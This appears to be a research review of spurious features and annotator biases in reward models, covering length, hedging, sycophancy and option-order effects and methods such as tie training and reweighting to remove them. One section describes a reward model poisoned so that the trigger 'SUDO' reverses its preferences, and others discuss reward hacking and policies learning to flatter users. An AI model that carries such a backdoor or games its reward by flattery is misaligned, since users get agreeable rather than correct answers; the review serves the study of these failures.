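Current reward models respond to several features that shouldn't affect their scores, including padding, hedging, agreement with the user and the order of answer options. The source of these effects is harder to establish, because most experiments change the text a reward model scores without asking people to judge the same change.

### Controlled edits to the responses

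*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. Four are recent, and most of these rank near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The fifth, which the OpenAssistant project released in 2023, uses a smaller network called DeBERTa.

One test for length bias used a language model to write a correct and an incorrect answer to each of a set of school maths problems. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The language model then padded the correct answers to an average of 477 words without changing their results. A reward model that ignores length should pick the correct answer equally often whether or not it is padded.

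The table also gives results for two other edits. One opens the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and the other has the user suggest a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise gets right.

| Reward model | Picks correct answer, concise | Picks correct answer, padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
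| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 23 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27 points | 31% |

The older model does no better than chance on the concise answers, and most of its apparent skill on the padded ones comes from their length. Developers curated the recent models' training data to remove the preference for long answers, and these models now often choose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Some penalty for padding is reasonable in a maths answer, but it shouldn't outweigh correctness.

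But on the ordinary responses in RewardBench 2, all five models tend to give longer responses higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.61. The same model can show both results if the longer responses in that benchmark are also better.

Fein and colleagues also found two biases that earlier work on reward models had not described. When a question lists the possible answers in a sentence, a reward model's accuracy depends on whether the correct one comes first or last. On maths questions the gap was 37 points for DeBERTa and 24 for Skywork-Llama-8B, though the latter had no gap on another benchmark. The other bias concerns writing style, which they measured by correlating each response's score with how much more probable the response was under one language model than under a panel of others. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in size, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular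 language models.

The edits to length, hedging and the user's suggestion show what changes the scores, which a correlation can't show. They don't distinguish a spurious feature from an annotator bias, because nobody asked people to choose between the edited responses. If labellers also mark down hedged answers, the reward models have learned that preference correctly. The effect of option order is unlikely to reflect an annotator bias, but it may not come from the comparisons either. Developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions, so the effect could come from the underlying language model. The style correlation is the least informative of these results, because some language models write better answers and could score higher for that reason.

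(Removing particular directions from the networks' internal activations reduced the effects of length, hedging and order, but not the other two without side effects.)

### Rewording, warnings and a planted trigger

In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers at ETH Zürich looked for changes to responses that reverse a reward model's choice but shouldn't reverse a person's. They began with pairs of responses that the model ranked correctly. In one test, GPT-4o reworded the parts of each response that most affected the score until the ranking flipped or it had done fifteen rounds. In another test, the researchers added a warning to the better response ("this response may be harmful or misleading") and an endorsement to the worse one.

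On comparisons about harmlessness, rewording flipped between 31% and 53% of the correct rankings, depending on the reward model, and the added sentences flipped between 27% and 76%. These figures overstate how often the problem would occur by accident, because the procedure tries changes until one works. Two of the four models ranked only 62% and 64% of the original pairs correctly, so many of their correct rankings were probably narrow and easy to overturn.

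The study assumes that the edits would not change people's preferences. That is plausible when an edit swaps in a synonym, but less so when it adds a warning, which might put off a human reader too. A reward model's sensitivity to rewording is therefore better evidence that it relies on a spurious feature than its sensitivity to the added sentences.

For one of the models, the cause is known because 10% of its training examples were deliberately poisoned so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its preferences. Adding the word flipped 92.5% of its correct rankings on harmlessness and 96.9% on a test of truthfulness. Since both responses share the prompt, the network must have learned a feature that combines the trigger with the content of the response. The trigger determined the labels in the poisoned examples, so it acts as an extreme annotator bias, and a model that matches the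 feature averages in such data has to learn it.

The researchers also examined the networks with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. For Skywork-Llama-8B, a classifier using these features distinguished reworded pairs from the originals 95% of the time, compared with 51% using the raw activations. When Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o, accuracy fell to 73%, so the classifier had partly learned patterns specific to GPT-4o's rewording. A feature that reacts to rewording isn't necessarily one that the model learned to reward from the comparisons.

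### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models themselves so they could compare models trained with and without a given human comparison. The comparisons came from PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the responses, and Community Alignment, where one model wrote them all. For each dataset, they trained 25 small reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss, leaving out different users each time, so that each comparison was in the training data of 20 models and missing from that of the other five.

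The 20 models have memorised the human choice if they give it a much higher probability than the five do. Verhoeven and colleagues then tested which properties of a comparison predict this gap, using 84 automatically labelled features of each response along with information about the users.

In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each response, apart from how strongly the user preferred the winner. The reward models had learned that some language models usually win. They memorised many of the training comparisons in which one of those models lost, and did badly on new comparisons of that kind. Similarly, they generalised to comparisons that the longer response won and memorised the ones it lost. Some of the most heavily memorised winners were a single word long. Puli and colleagues found the same division in their linear model.

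Reward models cannot rely on authorship in Community Alignment, because there is only one author. They did unusually badly on new comparisons from users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorise how the dataset's creators recruited its users. But the group's choices might differ from other people's or be less consistent, and either would also make them harder to predict without training on them.

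Training for three passes through the data probably increased the memorisation. Accuracy on new comparisons was highest after one pass, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. A larger network, with 3 billion parameters, gave similar results.

Verhoeven and colleagues describe their findings as associations, not causal effects, and their method can't separate spurious features from annotator biases. People also tended to prefer the language models that the reward models favoured. The identity of the model that wrote an answer could be a proxy for the answer's quality, which would make it a spurious feature, or for a style that people enjoy.

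### How often people prefer agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for annotator bias related to agreement with the user by studying annotators' choices directly. A language model graded how far each response validated the user's claims and whether the claims deserved that validation. Its judgements of inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of test items.

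| Dataset | Chosen response agrees more | Equal | Chosen response agrees less | MaxEnt weight on agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 0.10 |

The last column, calculated from the second and fourth, is the weight a MaxEnt model would give to agreement if that were its only feature. As with length, this weight doesn't show that anybody chose a response because it agreed.

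Splitting the comparisons by whether the user was right gives better evidence. For valid factual claims, the more agreeable response's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Agreement is correct in these cases, so labellers who care only about accuracy would also favour the agreeable response. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The 23.4-point margin looks like annotator bias, although the agreeable responses may also have been kinder or better written.

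Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is strongest when people judge replies to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena fits that explanation, but users of Community Alignment mostly wrote their own prompts too. The two datasets also differ in their instructions and in how similar the responses are, so comparing them doesn't settle whether the explanation is right.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when users in a dataset are usually right, there may be good reasons to prefer responses that agree with them, but a model trained on those preferences may still learn to agree in general. Agreement would then be a spurious feature that the model uses as a proxy for correctness, which it measures badly. Of the studies here, theirs comes closest to separating the two explanations, but it analyses human choices and doesn't test which explanation holds for a reward model trained on those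 choices.

### A logistic model of human choices

The earlier paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to directly testing a MaxEnt classifier on named features. For 15,000 response pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, GPT-4 judged whether the first response had more, less or about the same amount of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then used these judgments to fit a Bayesian logistic regression to the human choices.

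Their prior on each weight was a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 0.01. In MaxEnt terms, that is a tolerance of 1/(0.01 × 15,000), or 0.0067, on each feature's average. For a feature that differs in every pair, that is two-thirds of a percentage point of win rate, or about 1.6 standard errors. (Sharma and colleagues report the middle of each weight's distribution rather than the most probable value, so irrelevant features get small weights instead of exactly zero.)

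The model predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly. A neural preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, reached about 72%. Two dozen named features are therefore enough to predict these choices about as well as a large network does, though the network may rely on different features.

No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, a weight of roughly 0.24. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also had a positive weight. The result held when Sharma and colleagues left out parts of the data or removed other features one at a time.

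So a regularised MaxEnt model gave weight to agreement even when truthfulness was included as a feature, but this doesn't establish an annotator bias. GPT-4 judged truthfulness imperfectly, so if users' beliefs are usually right, agreement can gain weight just as length did when quality was measured with error. Removing features that GPT-4 recorded can't show the effect of anything it failed to record. The larger margin for valid claims in the same dataset also suggests that part of the weight reflects agreement with users who were right.

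A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues gives better evidence about the labellers. They collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who believed one of them. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. Their mistakes are a real bias in the labels. But they couldn't look anything up and were judging replies to someone else, so the mistakes may have come from being persuaded rather than from enjoying agreement.

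For the hardest misconceptions, the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred a reply that agreed with the misconception to a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. Across all misconceptions, it preferred the agreeing reply to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time, but this result is less telling because that correction gave no reasons.

### Regressing scores on intended and unintended features

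In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) applied regression to reward model scores instead of human choices. They compared two OpenAssistant models, one trained only on other datasets and one also trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 labelled each response for two target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. For each feature, the regression compared responses to the same prompt while holding the other features constant.

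Before training on HH-RLHF, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher. The advantage of an eloquent response fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points, on scales about 14 points wide. Training on human comparisons therefore shifted the scores towards harmlessness, which the developers intended to reward, and away from eloquence, which they didn't. The remaining advantage for eloquence could reflect labellers' tastes, a spurious correlation or the effects of the earlier datasets. "Spoiler" covers all three, since it means only a feature the developers didn't intend to reward. Running the same regression on the human choices would help distinguish them, because labellers' tastes would be unlikely to explain a feature that raised the scores but had no weight in the choices.

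The trained model disagreed with the human choice in 26% of pairs, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. That figure is weak evidence about spurious features, because even the quality-only model disagreed with 25% of the choices in the original 100 comparisons. When the reward model and the human choice differed, GPT-4's labels often matched the reward model's. In pairs where the reward model disagreed with people both before and after training, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the reward model agreed both times.

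Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell by three points, to 71%. Among the features they tracked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. Making the chosen response less positive, or the rejected one more positive, raised the odds of a new disagreement by 12 or 13%. Tone therefore affects the scores, but without new human judgements of the rewritten pairs, we can't tell whether tone is a spurious feature.

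### Replacing the neural score with a few rated attributes

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) used a logistic model on named features as the reward model itself. A language model rated each response on 13 attributes, including factuality, relevance, readability and excessive length. A regularised logistic regression then combined these ratings and the response's length into a score, so training adjusted only 14 weights. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model by fine-tuning Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter network, on the same data.

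To measure over-optimisation, they used another reward model as a "gold" labeller and trained the standard and compositional models on its choices. They then picked the highest-scoring of up to 256 responses to each prompt. As the number of responses grew, the standard model's score diverged from the gold score. The compositional models' scores also diverged, but later and by less.

The gold model's choices count as correct in this experiment, so its biases can't cause over-optimisation. The remaining possible causes include chance correlations, spurious features and poor extrapolation to unusual responses, and the experiment doesn't separate them. For HH-RLHF, the gold labeller was the same DeBERTa model that Fein and colleagues later found to strongly favour padded answers, so a reward model that matched it closely would have learned to favour them too.

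In another test, each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, and Claude 2 compared the pick with a random response from the same set.

| Reward model | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP (answers from online forums) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic fit on GPT-3.5's ratings | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Logistic fit on Flan-T5's ratings | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard reward model | 58.8% | 56.4% |

On the forum data, the difference between the two models built on Flan-T5 is smaller than its standard error. Claude 2 may also share some of the raters' preferences, so these win rates can't distinguish spurious features from annotator biases either.

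Go and colleagues attribute the compositional model's advantage to its choice of features and small number of weights. The logistic form can't explain it, because the standard reward model uses the same formula and loss. As evidence that the number of weights matters, they report that two compositional models trained on separate halves of the data gave similar scores even to highly optimised responses, while the scores of two standard models diverged. This is what we would expect if having fewer weights makes a model less likely to fit chance correlations. Better ratings also matter, since replacing Flan-T5 with GPT-3.5 improved the results without changing the features or the formula.

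A reward model built on a fixed list of features can't use a feature outside the list unless the ratings of the listed features reflect it. For example, a language model asked whether a response has enough detail may partly be measuring its length. The list also doesn't limit how heavily the reward model relies on the features it includes. Go and colleagues included length because it helped to predict choices in the forum data, and the regression will give it whatever weight the data support.

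None of these experiments isolates the effect of the maximum entropy principle. The neural reward models and the logistic fits all use the Bradley–Terry loss or a close variant, so comparisons between them vary the features, the data or the model size, but not the principle. Isolating it would require fitting the same fixed features to the same human comparisons twice, once with log loss and once with a loss that corresponds to a different entropy, such as the one Farnia and Tse derive for classification errors. The experiment would also need a feature that people demonstrably ignore when everything else is equal, so that any weight on it could be counted as spurious.

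## Removing a spurious feature by changing the constraints

A MaxEnt reward model gives length whatever weight makes its predictions match the data on length. A developer who thinks that weight is wrong can change what the model has to match or adjust the weight after fitting. Both require knowledge that isn't in the comparisons, such as which feature is spurious or which responses are equally good.

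### Leaving the feature out

The simplest change is to delete the constraint on length, which requires knowing only that length shouldn't count. In the noisy-quality example, measured quality and length are each right 80% of the time. Deleting the length constraint leaves measured quality as the only feature, so accuracy stays at 65% when the link between length and quality reverses.

This works because no other feature in that model is related to length. Suppose we add a third feature, the number of paragraphs, and the longer response has more paragraphs in 90% of comparisons, regardless of quality. The constraint on paragraphs is redundant while length is in the model, so their weight is zero, but removing length raises it to 0.36. Optimising a policy with β = 4 would then multiply the odds of an answer with many paragraphs, against an otherwise equal one with few, by about 4.3.

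Core features can also stand in for length. Suppose labellers put a weight of 1 on correctness, 1 on completeness and 0.5 on length itself, and the longer response is the more complete one 80% of the time. A model without a length feature gives completeness a weight of 1.26 and correctness 0.97. It retains part of the labellers' preference for length by overweighting completeness.

Many entries of a neural reward model's last hidden state carry some information about length, so there is no single length feature to delete. If a developer hides a few of these entries during training, the model can still get information about length from the others.

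### Fitting the feature and then dropping its weight

It is better to keep length in the model during fitting, so that no other feature has to serve as a proxy for it, and then set length's weight to zero before scoring new responses. In the noisy-quality example, this gives measured quality a weight of 0.47 and paragraphs a weight of zero, and accuracy after the reversal rises from 50% to 65%. In the example with completeness, both core features keep their correct weight of 1.

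Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous chatbots, uses this method to control for style. Its Bradley–Terry regression includes a strength for each chatbot and the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths. Length-controlled AlpacaEval applies the same idea to an automatic test in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with a reference chatbot's. It fits a logistic regression with a length term, then reports the win rate the regression predicts with that term set to zero.

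The method is harder to justify when a feature is partly legitimate. If longer answers cover more of the question and the regression has no measure of coverage, the length term also captures the effect of coverage, and dropping it penalises thorough chatbots. In the noisy-quality example, dropping length raises the log loss on the original source from 0.625 to 0.650. That increase matters for a leaderboard, where longer answers may still be more complete. It matters less when the scores will train a policy, because the policy can add words without adding coverage. A developer who wants to keep the legitimate part has to measure coverage separately and include it in the fit.

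A single weight also can't describe a preference that depends on the prompt. Suppose labellers give length a weight of 0.8 for essays and −0.4 for summaries, with equal numbers of each. A model with one length feature gives it a weight of about 0.2, and removing that feature doesn't correct either preference. The model needs a separate length term for each kind of prompt, and someone must then decide which of those terms are legitimate.

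Neural reward models need an equivalent of the length term. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes ODIN, a design that gives the network one output for length and another for quality, and uses only the quality output to train the policy. The comparisons determine only the sum of the two outputs, so the developer also has to stop the quality output from tracking length.

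SteerRM instead intervenes in a reward model after training. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find the internal features that respond to Markdown formatting, and suppresses them whenever the model scores a response. In the best result from its main tests, as quoted by Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) in *Patterning in Practice*, accuracy rose by 10.3 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, and fell by 5.5 points on the easy pairs. SteerRM needs no retraining, but it needs examples of the same text with and without formatting.

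### Adding ties

A developer can also change the averages by adding data. Tie training adds pairs of responses that are equal in core features but differ in spurious ones, and labels them at random. The longer response wins half of these pairs, which pulls the average for length towards the value that a model without length would predict. If the model's score difference on a tie is m, its expected log loss is

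ln 2 + ln cosh(m/2) ≈ 0.693 + m²/8

This is lowest when the two scores are equal. Core features don't differ within the pair, so only changing the weights on spurious features can reduce it.

Moya and colleagues derive how far those weights shrink under their straight-line approximation. Let a be the share of ordinary comparisons in the training data, λ₀ the average squared difference in each spurious feature within them, and σ² the same quantity within the ties. If the spurious features are uncorrelated with one another, the share of the spurious weight that remains is at most

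aλ₀ / (aλ₀ + (1 − a)σ²)

If ties make up 25% of the data and their spurious differences have five times the usual variance, the bound is 0.75 / (0.75 + 1.25), or about 0.38. In the noisy-quality example, an exact fit with the same mixture lowers the weight on length from 0.47 to 0.16 and raises the weight on measured quality to 0.57. Measured quality then has more weight than length, and accuracy after the reversal returns to 65%.

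That calculation assumes the tied responses are equal in *measured* quality. If they are equal in true quality but their measured quality differs at random, the ties also penalise the weight on measured quality. When the differences in the two features are the same size, both weights shrink equally, and accuracy after the reversal remains at 50%. Ties therefore work best when the responses differ greatly in the spurious feature and very little in anything the model uses to judge quality.

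In the experiment with invented hotels, ties improved accuracy as follows.

| Training data | Same correlation as in training | Correlation suppressed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The extra data alone doesn't explain the gain, since ties with little contrast in the spurious attributes raised accuracy under reversal to only 77%. The model trained with high-contrast ties did better under reversal than under suppression, which is odd because a remaining positive weight on the spurious attributes would produce the opposite order. Either the weight had become slightly negative or the two test sets differed in difficulty.

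In the companion experiment with a small neural network, accuracy under reversal rose from about 25% to 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data. The benefit appeared only when the training set was large enough for chance errors to be small.

### Choosing which ties to use

Ties take computation and sometimes labelling, and some are more useful than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, from October 2026, Moya and colleagues calculate how much each tie affects the model's reliance on spurious features. A tie changes the weights in proportion to tanh(m/2), where m is again the model's score difference. A tie with a score difference of 2 has nearly eight times the effect of one with a difference of 0.2, if both pairs of responses differ equally in the spurious features. A tie whose responses already have equal scores doesn't change the weights.

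Because features are correlated, a tie can change the model in a direction that increases its total reliance on spurious features. The best rule for selecting ties accounts for this, but it requires knowing the spurious features and the curvature of the loss. A simpler rule uses only the scores and selects the ties with the largest score differences. The paper proves that among rules that use only scores, this one is best on average if the spurious differences follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as the ordinary data. In its experiments, from linear models to language models, both rules matched the effect of randomly chosen ties with fewer ties.

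The rule that needs less computation favours mistaken ties, in which one response is really better. The model may score the two responses far apart because of that difference in quality, and the rule will then pick the pair. Random labels on these pairs weaken the core features. The paper limits the problem by taking the preferred response from an ordinary comparison and editing it in a way meant to preserve its quality.

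### Whether anyone can recognise a tie

Building ties seems to require the judgement that the reward model lacks, since someone must reliably tell that two responses are equally good. Moya and colleagues reply that ties need not be exact. Their neural network and language model both improved with pairs of nearly equal quality. They add that a developer who knows the spurious feature can produce a tie directly by editing a response. A developer who only suspects certain features, such as wordiness or formatting, can vary each of them while preserving the content. A developer who suspects no particular feature can build pairs from answers to other prompts, which can vary many features at once. Moya and colleagues say that building good ties automatically remains an open problem.

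The method's proponents concede that ties can't make a model better than the best judgement available. Ties are meant to correct a model that learned the wrong pattern from good labels, and careful judgement on a few pairs can still correct errors the model learned from hasty judgement on many.

This answer works well for padding, because checking that an added paragraph says nothing new is much easier than grading a response from scratch. It works poorly for persuasiveness, because a judge who overrates persuasive responses will call a pair equal when the more persuasive response is worse. Such mistakes correlate with the spurious feature, so they train the model to keep it, whereas random mistakes about equality mostly dilute the training signal.

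### Comparisons built by shuffling and rewriting

Robust reward model training (RRM) creates tied pairs without asking anyone to judge quality. For a given prompt, it pairs two answers written for other prompts and labels them a tie, since neither responds to the prompt. It also pairs an answer written for the prompt with one written for another prompt, and labels the first as better. Neither kind of pair requires the developer to name a spurious feature.

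*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) describes Crome, a method that combines edited answers with off-topic ties. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them, such as factual accuracy. Each original and its rewrite form a new comparison. In MaxEnt terms, these comparisons vary one core feature at a time, which weakens its correlation with other features. The rewrites may still change length along with accuracy, so Crome also places the edited pairs under unrelated questions and labels them as ties.

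The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for three reward models built on Gemma-2-9B and trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

| Training data | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Crome's lead over RRM comes almost entirely from safety questions, and Crome does worse on hard chat. The safety gain could come from information about harmful answers supplied by the rewriting model as much as from any reduction in spurious weight. The ablations are more informative about spurious features. Every kind of tie that Srivastava and colleagues tried adding to the edited comparisons gave higher accuracy than training on those comparisons alone, both on RewardBench and on reWordBench, which alters the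 wording of responses without changing their meaning.

Training on off-topic ties relies on an answer losing its virtues when the question changes. The answer does lose its correctness and relevance, but it keeps its clear writing and harmless content, so the ties also train the model to ignore those. Off-topic ties can't train the model to ignore flattery that endorses a user's mistaken belief, because the answer no longer endorses that belief once the prompt is about something else.

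### Penalising dependence on a measured attribute

If the developer can name and measure the spurious attributes, training can penalise any relation between them and the scores. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) does this with a method called PRISM. One term penalises the squared correlation between the scores and each attribute within a training batch. Another requires the preferred response to outscore the other by slightly more when the two have similar attributes, because those attributes then can't explain the preference. This second term's coefficient never exceeds 0.1, so it shifts the log-odds by at most 0.1.

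An 8-billion-parameter PRISM model scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for the best competing method and 84.7% for a standard model on the same base network. The 84.7% is the average of the standard model's scores in the four categories, but the paper also lists 83.6% for a model with identical category scores. On RM-Bench, PRISM scored 71.0%, and the best of the other models listed scored 70.1%.

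PRISM's accuracy on RM-Bench was 90.6% on the easy pairs but only 46.9% on the hard pairs, where one of the other models reached 53.0%. Style therefore still decided many of PRISM's rankings. Ye and colleagues nevertheless report correlations near zero between its scores and length, tone and sycophancy on the same benchmark. A correlation across all prompts can be near zero even when style affects which response in each pair scores higher, and they do not measure Markdown formatting.

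Their list of attributes also includes creativity and helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4o. Training a reward model to be uncorrelated with helpfulness stops it from measuring something it should measure.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues sort responses into bins by an attribute such as length and penalise the model when the whole distribution of its scores differs between bins. A second, conditional version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses.

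They tested both versions by adding the sentence "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of comparisons and to the rejected one in the rest. They then trained a policy on each reward model and drew 50 answers to each test prompt. With the standard reward model, all 50 answers contained the sentence on 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%. The conditional version suits this dataset because, among chosen responses and among rejected ones, whether the sentence was added doesn't depend on the response's content. But the user in these prompts always suggests the correct answer, so the experiment measures reliance on a phrase, not willingness to endorse mistakes.

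The conditional penalty can also lower accuracy. When all the positive film reviews in the training data mentioned music, the model became biased towards predicting "positive" for reviews that mentioned it. The conditional penalty reduced this bias from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy on reviews mentioning music fell from 74% to 56%. The unconditional penalty reduced the bias only to 9.5 but raised accuracy to 88%.

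### Corrections that go too far

Making scores independent of length is the wrong goal when better responses really are longer. In the original 100 comparisons, the fitted model gives length no weight, but its scores still correlate with length because the better response is usually longer. A penalty strong enough to remove that correlation would lower the weight on length to −0.74. The model would then give the shorter of two equally good responses odds of about two to one.

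Two other popular corrections have the same flaw. Post-hoc calibration estimates how a finished model's scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Balancing gives more weight to comparisons the shorter response won, until longer and shorter responses win equally often. The table shows the weight on length after each correction in three of the worked examples.

| Correction | Quality measured exactly | Quality measured with 80% accuracy | Labellers favour length |
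|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Fit length, then drop its weight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract the trend with length | −0.66 | −0.17 | −0.54 |
| Force zero correlation with length | −0.74 | −0.16 | −0.54 |
| Balance wins between longer and shorter | −0.62 | −0.15 | −0.45 |

The last three rows overshoot because they treat the whole association with length as spurious, even the part explained by quality. Some developers may accept a mild bias against length to guard against padding, but they should know they are adding one. Fein and colleagues found that recent reward models often choose a short wrong answer over a long correct one, which is what overcorrection would produce.

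### Reweighting the comparisons

Reweighting the comparisons can make the balancing exact. If every comparison that the longer response lost counts exp(w) times as much as the others, where w is the fitted weight on length, the log-odds of the longer response winning fall by w for every pair of responses. In the noisy-quality example, w is 0.47, so those comparisons should count 1.61 times as much. Refitting then gives measured quality a weight of 0.47 and length a weight of zero, the same as dropping the length weight from the original fit. A developer has to include quality in the model when estimating w, which is difficult when quality is hidden inside a neural network.

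*Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) uses a method that does not name the spurious feature. Wang and colleagues train a reward model on 74,508 comparisons, then estimate how giving each comparison more weight would change the model's loss on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard pairs. (They call this response a susceptibility, a term borrowed from physics.) They use these estimates to calculate the smallest change in the comparisons' weights that should raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on hard ones, and retrain the model from scratch. A second version sets separate targets for five subject areas, which makes fifteen targets instead of three.

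| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

On chat questions with three targets, easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5% and hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, so style ended up having almost no effect there. On code, neither accuracy changed by more than half a percentage point.

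The method's target comes from RM-Bench, which is also used to measure the results, so these gains partly show that the method meets its own target. Accuracy fell on RewardBench 2, which is a more independent check but not a fully independent one, because Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing their settings.

The three-target version also unintentionally reduced the model's accuracy on easy pairs from 96.3% to 52.2% for harmless requests that sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training comparisons in which a full answer beat a short refusal. The method had reduced their average weight to 0.27, mainly because the winning answers were much longer. Restoring those weights to 1 recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy and kept the gain on hard pairs. Length was a legitimate sign of quality in these comparisons, but a target based only on style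 could not preserve that signal.

Estimating the responses took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The resulting weights can be reused within a model family. Accuracy on hard pairs rose by 16.0 points on a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 on a larger one, but by only 2.8 on a Llama model.

### Biases that labellers share

If labellers themselves like flattery, a remedy works only if it overrides their votes.

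| Remedy | Does it remove an annotator bias? |
|---|---|
| Leave the feature out | Only partly, since correlated features take over |
| Fit it, then drop its weight | Yes, if the regression measures the feature |
| Ties | Yes, if the judge of equality doesn't share the bias |
| Off-topic ties | Only for flattery that doesn't depend on the prompt |
| Rewritten comparisons | Only if the rewriting model doesn't share the bias |
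| Penalise a measured attribute | Yes, with a risk of overcorrection |
| Reweight towards a benchmark | Yes, if the benchmark tests for that bias |

Ties collected from labellers who themselves favour length would not help remove that preference from the model. In the example, the labellers' weights of 0.90 on quality and 0.49 on length make them indifferent when the longer response is worse by 0.55 of the usual quality gap. Random labels on those pairs teach the model to trade quality for length at exactly that rate, which it already does. Companies that let annotators mark two answers as equally good could use those ties to remove a chance association, or a feature that annotators ignore, but not a preference that annotators share.

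Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, ask when the data alone could identify the qualities that should count. They treat a text as the product of hidden variables and prove two results. The first applies when the developer has a measured stand-in for the spurious factor, such as length. If changing the stand-in visibly changes the distribution of everything spurious, a model can recover the hidden variables that are statistically independent of the stand-in. This method has the same weakness as forcing zero correlation, in a stronger form. When better answers are usually longer, quality isn't independent of length, so the method classes quality as spurious.

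The second result needs no stand-in but uses several labellers, each of whom scores responses by a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables. If their preferences vary enough, a model can recover the variables they all use. These are the right variables only if every labeller cares about every legitimate quality and no spurious factor influences all of them. Factual accuracy drops out of the shared set if even one labeller ignores it. Flattery would also drop out if only some labellers responded to it, but Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor that influences every labeller can't be distinguished from a legitimate one.
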